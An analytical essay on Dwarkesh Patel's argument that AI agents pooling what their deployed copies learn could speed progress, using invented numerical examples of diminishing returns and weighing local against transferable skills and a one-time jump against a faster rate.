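Patel replies that the work of training a model has to be repeated for every small task. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides and then another for the lab's next small task, while a person can learn each task without one.

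### How quickly a pool fills up

Patel himself expects diminishing returns. In the December essay, he predicts that the first 1,000 agents working as consultants will each learn a lot and that the next 1,000 will learn less. He doubts that the millionth will see anything very important that the other 999,999 missed.

Whether he is right depends on what share of problems are rare. As an invented example, suppose an agent meets 100 problems a year whose solutions would help elsewhere. Fifty are of kinds that one in 10 workplaces meets in a year, 30 are of kinds that one in 1,000 meets, and 20 are of kinds that one in 100,000 meets. If a share p of workplaces meets a given kind of problem in a year, the chance that at least one of N other copies meets it in that time is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

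| Other copies in the pool | Problems, out of 100, that another copy has already met |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33 |
| 100 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 82 |
| 100,000 | 93 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 |

The first 1,000 copies cover 69 problems and the second 1,000 add seven. Going from 100,000 copies to a million also adds about seven. So the millionth copy adds almost nothing by itself, as Patel suspects, but the last 900,000 together still matter. He also guesses that the returns might follow a power law in the number of copies. Each tenfold increase would then cover the same fraction of the remaining problems, so progress would continue, but each further problem would take more copies to cover.

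*Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes an exchange in which Patel put the merging argument to Nadella. Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if one model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously. But he said no model has that position, since even in coding, companies use several models. In the invented example, dividing 10,000 copies evenly between three vendors lowers the number of covered problems only from 82 to 80. Competition between vendors may therefore affect which of them profits from pooling much more than it affects how much pooling helps.

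### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that an agent lacks a lot of knowledge on its first day and that much of this knowledge is local. They disagree mainly about how much general know-how nobody has written down. Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. If office work contains many skills like this, models have learned less from public text than it seems.

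The example also counts against the simplest form of pooling, sharing written notes, because notes that can't teach one student wouldn't work for a thousand copies either. Skills of this kind would have to pass between copies through their weights. In the discussion under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a commenter similarly argued that models can learn the rules of chess from text in their context, but can't learn from it to play like the best humans. The post's author replied that a model would keep improving if it wrote down its mistakes and why it made them, but neither of them offered a test.

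AI companies' spending on experts suggests that public text left out a lot of valuable general know-how, but also that a developer can buy it without access to any customer's work. The case for pooling is therefore strongest for lessons that experts can't produce on request. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases in real use. What one agent learns from an unusual case could then help every other agent, but the developer has to wait for the case to happen.

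As an alternative to pooling private experience, another commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, who runs the website Gwern.net, recommends publishing notes and documentation where developers will collect them, so that the next model learns from them in training. This suits people whose notes don't need to stay private. A third commenter suggested that companies could train local copies in the skills they need, and that developers could train the next general model on that work once someone had filtered out the sensitive parts. Under that plan the two sides almost agree, because the general gains would come with the next model, which would have learned them from deployed copies.

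Even if a lot of know-how is unwritten, it might not be general. Most of Patel's examples of missing skills are local, such as his own preferences, his channel's audience and one lab's slides. He writes that people underrate how much company-specific skill most jobs require. He uses this against those who expect developers to train every skill in advance, but it also weakens his own case for merging, because an agent won't learn how one lab prepares its slides from the lessons of 1,000 law firms.

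He could answer that lessons don't need to transfer between jobs, because a merged model that simply remembered every job it had learned, and could do them all, would be extraordinary. That is a good answer about the model's total range, but a client who wants a bookkeeper gains nothing from the copies that became biologists, unless the job needs an unusual mix of skills. To improve as a bookkeeper, the model needs lessons from other bookkeeping jobs.

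Patel's side has a better answer from statistics, which is that a model can learn how workplaces vary. After seeing slides from 500 labs, a model might need only a few examples from the next one, even if no two labs prepared their slides the same way.

Critics can reply that the workplaces could be artificial. A commenter on Patel's December essay, who defends *AI 2027*'s scenario of rapid progress, suggested that training in enough different environments might produce agents that can work out an unfamiliar situation as they go, taking notes. If artificial environments are good enough for this, a developer can teach adaptation without any customer's experience. They may not be good enough, because real companies have odd arrangements that nobody designing an environment would think of.

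The same commenter proposed considering all the copies together. As a group, they might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job but could still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data.

Pooling experience works much better for transferable skills than for local ones. Suppose a person takes six months to become productive, and an AI needs 1,000 times as much data. One copy would need 500 years. Ten thousand copies in similar jobs would need about 18 days, if their experience adds up perfectly. But for a skill that only one company uses, the 20 copies that work there would need 25 years. The commenter gives the extreme case of war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win one.

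These figures are too pessimistic about simple local facts, which an agent can learn from a few examples and keep as text. They apply better to local skills that notes can't convey. A large company might also have thousands of copies instead of 20. Patel expects a new AI worker to read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and take on the skills of the company's other AI workers. At a company that size, pooling experience internally could add a great deal, but a podcaster with one AI editor would gain nothing from it.

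A fourth commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed an intermediate approach, in which a legal AI company could train a model for law, then specialize it by country, firm and department. A lesson learned at one level would reach everyone below it, and nobody would have to decide whether it was useful to the whole world. The commenter thinks companies do little of this now because general models improve so fast that specializing them is hardly worth the trouble.

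### A single jump or a faster rate

A forecast that pooled experience will have a large effect can mean that agents' performance will rise once, when copies first get access to each other's lessons, or that agents will improve faster every year from then on.

Suppose a model's score would rise by 10 points a year without pooling, and pooling adds 15 points once. If those 15 points arrive evenly over five years, the score rises by 13 points a year for five years and then by 10 again. If pooling instead permanently raised the rate to 13, the two cases would look identical for the first five years, but after ten years the total gain would be 130 points rather than 115. Patel expects a gradual start, since he thinks companies will release weak versions of continual learning first and take another five to ten years to reach the human level.

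A single jump can be enormous, and it requires only that copies hold useful lessons that other copies lack. Patel's June argument is about a jump, because a model that has merged what its copies learned in every job has reached a much higher level whether or not it keeps improving. Greenblatt noted in his reply that the change might not be so rapid if learning efficiently from few examples takes a lot of computing power.

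The claim that pooling permanently speeds up improvement needs stronger assumptions. In the example of rare problems, 1,000 copies gain as much experience in ten years as 10,000 copies gain in one. If the kinds of problem never change, the 1,000 copies' coverage rises more and more slowly, from 69 to 82 over the last nine years. The pool would stay useful because lessons about products and rules go out of date and need replacing. But a pool that replaces lessons only as fast as they expire keeps agents at a higher level without making them improve any faster.

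Su's proposal does concern the rate of progress. If public data really have run out, progress may slow, and a steady flow of private experience could keep it going. This would work only if private work kept producing general lessons that the pool didn't already contain, and Patel's argument about the millionth consultant gives reason to doubt that it would. Sending copies into new kinds of work would help until they had covered most kinds.

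Baxter's theory implies that learning to adapt faster wouldn't lead to ever-faster improvement, because an agent still has to learn part of each new workplace for itself, however large the pool of experience is. Pooling would save time whenever an agent changed jobs or a company changed its systems, but the saving would have a limit.

Agents could also use what they learn to do better AI research, which would speed up everything else. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel treats this as a separate route to superintelligence. It could work even if copies in other jobs never shared what they learned. Without this route, Patel's expectation of diminishing returns supports a large jump much better than it supports his December claim that continual learning will be the main driver of progress once AI reaches the human level.
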